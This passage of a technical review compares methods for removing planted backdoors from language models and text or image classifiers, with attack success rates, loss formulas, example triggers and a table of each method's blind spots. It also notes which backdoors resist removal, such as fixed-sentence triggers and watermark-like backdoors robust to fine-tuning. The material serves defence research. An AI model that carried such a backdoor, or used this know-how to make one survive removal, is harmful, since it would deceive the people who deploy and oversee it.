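The ASR fell to an average of 4.41% across three models and three triggers. Clean accuracy fell by no more than half a point in any test, and the average MMLU score rose by about half a point. However, the backdoor in all nine tests only added "Aha" to a film-review label. Locphylax also reduced the ASR to at most 8.25% for backdoors from weight editing and from training on human feedback. A trigger based on sentence structure was harder to remove and still worked 23.1% of the time.

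Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues (2026), in *BackFlush*, got much worse results when they tried Locphylax on backdoors that produced hate speech and misinformation, among other outputs. It left attack success rates of 13.3%, 27.1% and 22.9% on three models. Clean accuracy on one of them fell from 95.5% to 87.8%, and perplexity on simple stories rose by 57% to 85%. They were testing a rival to their own method and may not have tuned it well, but the results suggest that the losses are not as small for every backdoor as they were in the original tests.

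### Unlearning ordinary facts instead

BackFlush also teaches the model something and then removes it, but the added material is clean. The defender trains the suspect model on general-knowledge questions, which it should keep, and on science questions, which it will unlearn. One version unlearns them by gradient ascent. The other turns their activations around. If h₀ is the average activation vector for the science questions before unlearning and h is the current one, the loss is

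1 − cos(h, −h₀).

This starts at 2, when h and h₀ are equal, and reaches zero when h points the opposite way from h₀. The defender keeps training on the general-knowledge questions throughout.

| Model | ASR before | ASR after ascent | ASR after rotation | Perplexity before | After ascent | After rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 93.6% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 5.7 | 10.5 | 6.4 |
| Llama | 93.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% | 5.8 | 11.4 | 7.3 |
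| Qwen | 98.5% | 2.3% | 0.7% | 5.5 | 9.2 | 6.1 |

Rotation is clearly better for ordinary text, although it still raises perplexity by 11% to 25%. Accuracy on the retained questions rose slightly for two models and fell by 1.1 points for the third. But neither these questions nor the simple stories test the model's knowledge of science, which is what the removal is most likely to damage.

Rachapudi and colleagues also do not compare BackFlush with the same training on general-knowledge questions alone, so they cannot separate the effect of unlearning from that of further fine-tuning. The sizes of two of the models are uncertain, because they are listed as about one billion parameters in the text but seven or eight billion in the results table.

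The rotation version preserves watermarks, which are hidden triggers that a model's owner uses to prove ownership, whereas gradient ascent destroyed them. This is useful for owners but slightly worrying for defenders, since Rachapudi and colleagues say that watermarks and backdoors work in the same way. They assume that the watermark is robust to fine-tuning and editing, so an equally robust backdoor might survive too.

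BackFlush can run without a clean model, but its detection step needs one. The defender gives examples of a new backdoor to both the suspect model and a clean model, then compares their initial losses. A lower loss in the suspect model suggests that it already has a backdoor.

### How far unlearning spreads

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled test of whether removing one backdoor removes others. The test used two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon. The models had eight backdoors in four pairs: switching to French or German, describing something positive or negative, printing "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", and writing in capitals or lower case. Each trigger consisted of three unusual words, such as "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" for French.

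The removal procedure trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary web text in which 1% of the examples contained the backdoor's trigger followed by the normal continuation. Backdoors did not weaken in a control model trained on the same kind of text without triggers, so any wider effect must come from unlearning the trigger and not from extra training.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, while removing "BOB" left it nearly unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and their ASR usually stayed near 100% after the other kinds of backdoor were removed. A defender who planted and removed a language-switching backdoor could therefore miss one triggered by a fixed sentence.

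To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compare how different removals change the model. Take prompts that contain the French trigger, and let dᵢ be the average change that a removal causes in the activations of component i, measured by cosine distance. Their measure of the difference between two removals is

CASD = |d₁ − d₁′| + |d₂ − d₂′| + …,

where d belongs to the removal of French and d′ to the removal of another backdoor. If the changes in two components are (0.5, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.2), the CASD is 0.2. A lower CASD went with a lower remaining ASR, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B and at least 0.87 in the other Llama and Qwen models.

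The correlation does not show why some removals spread. Suppressing the French backdoor in any way would probably cause similar changes on prompts with the French trigger. CASD measures the size of each change but not its direction. A defender can't use CASD to predict success, because calculating it requires the attacker's trigger.

The Gaperon results come closest to a real defence. These models acquired their French and German backdoors during pretraining, and Bouger and colleagues added the other six later. Removing the lower-case backdoor also weakened the French and German ones. Bouger and colleagues suggest that defenders could plant and remove their own backdoors to weaken others, but they have not tested this against an unknown attack. Because all eight triggers had the same form, the models may partly have learned to ignore any string of three odd words.

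They report no substantial loss of general ability on tests including MMLU. But these tests are in English, and the French trigger in Gaperon shares attention heads with ordinary French, so the most likely damage, which is to the model's French, could go unnoticed.

### Aiming the unlearning away from the clean task

A planted backdoor affects the attacker's backdoor only if the two overlap. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* examines what kind of unlearning task would remove the backdoor completely and leave the clean task alone. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) define complete unlearning as giving the same outputs as a clean model on both clean and triggered inputs, which is a stricter criterion than a low attack success rate (ASR).

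They analyse a simplified network whose output changes in proportion to its weights. Let θ₀ be the initial weights, θ_c the weights after learning the clean task and θ_b the weights after the backdoor. The unlearning updates should be

parallel to θ_b − θ_c, and perpendicular to θ_c − θ₀.

The first condition aims the updates at the backdoor, and the second keeps them from affecting the clean task. As with projection, both can hold only if the clean and backdoor directions are perpendicular. Reversing the exact change the backdoor made to the model would restore the clean model, but the defender doesn't know that change.

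BI-BAU approximates the two conditions by altering clean pictures. For each picture outside the target class, it searches for a small change that makes the backdoored model predict the target but would not change a clean model's prediction. The defender has no clean model, so the method uses the partly repaired model instead. It alternates between finding altered pictures and training the model to label them correctly, which should make the partly repaired model a better substitute with each round.

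The search also rewards pictures for which

(z′ − z)·(w_b − w)

is large. Here z and z′ are the activations before the last layer for the original and altered picture, and w_b and w are the last layer's weights in the backdoored and current models. A large value means that the alteration moves the activations in the backdoor's direction. A second term controls the angle between z′ − z and z, with a setting k. At k = 1 it favours 90°, which should keep the alteration away from the picture's ordinary features. These are approximations, since they replace directions in the whole network with directions near its last layer.

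BI-BAU needs a small clean dataset, and the basic version also needs the target class. Zhu and colleagues report that the ASR stays low even after attempts to revive the backdoor, and that performance on clean data remains high. They acknowledge that the clean and backdoor tasks can overlap substantially, which is why they made the angle adjustable. The method could still fail if the overlap is strong enough, because no angle would remove the whole backdoor without damaging the clean task.

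### Making the trigger irrelevant

Unlearning by gradient ascent can also leave the trigger working with a different output. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, explain why. Suppose a classifier sorts news into four subjects, and a triggered article has a probability of 0.90 for the attacker's target, "Sports". The other probabilities are 0.07 for "Business", 0.02 for "World" and 0.01 for "Science". Gradient ascent on the loss for "Sports" changes the four scores in proportion to

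−0.10, +0.07, +0.02 and +0.01.

The score for "Sports" falls, but the score for "Business" rises most, whatever the article is about. If the model then labels every triggered article "Business", its ASR for "Sports" is zero even though the trigger still controls the answer.

Chapagain and colleagues instead train the model to treat a text in the same way with and without the trigger. Their method, TICU, takes clean labelled texts, inserts a known or reconstructed trigger into a copy of each, and minimises

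L = L_clean + λ₁L_pred + λ₂L_rep + λ₃‖θ − θ_b‖².

L_clean is the ordinary classification loss on the clean texts. L_pred is the KL divergence between the two sets of predicted probabilities, summed in both directions. L_rep is one minus the cosine similarity between the two texts' activations. The last term keeps the weights close to those of the backdoored model.

If the KL divergence in one direction is at most ε, the trigger cannot change any class's probability by more than √(ε/2), so a divergence of 0.02 limits the change to 0.1. But training lowers the average divergence only for the triggers used in training, and Chapagain and colleagues point out that this does not guarantee deletion.

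The first and last terms protect ordinary behaviour. Without L_clean, training could minimise the middle two by making the model give every text the same answer, or by making clean texts look like triggered ones. The last term reduces damage to abilities that the clean texts don't test, but keeping the weights close to those of the backdoored model may leave more of the backdoor that could be revived.

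In tests on three text-classification datasets, TICU improved accuracy on triggered texts compared with existing methods and limited the loss on clean ones.

### Requirements and blind spots

The last column lists losses that the measurements in the third column could miss, not losses that researchers have necessarily observed.

| Method | What the defender needs | Ordinary behaviour measured | Damage this could miss |
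|---|---|---|---|
| TBAR | Trigger and target, or a good reconstruction | Overall clean accuracy, including on other datasets | Loss of the target class |
| BD-VAX | Clean examples and a guess at the attacker's kind of output | General ability tests, mainly for one backdoor | Weaker refusals; loss of an adapter's special skill |
| Locphylax | Clean data for the task | Task accuracy and MMLU | Worse ordinary text, as in the BackFlush tests |
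| BackFlush | Two sets of clean questions; a clean model for detection | Accuracy on retained questions, perplexity on stories, watermarks | Loss of knowledge related to the unlearned questions |
| Planting and unlearning, as Bouger and colleagues propose | Ordinary text and a planted backdoor that overlaps with the attacker's | General tests such as MMLU | Worse French or German |
| BI-BAU | Small clean dataset; target class in the basic version | Performance on the clean task | Losses concentrated in a few classes |
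| TICU | Known or reconstructed trigger; clean labelled texts | Accuracy on clean and triggered texts | Loss of abilities outside classification |
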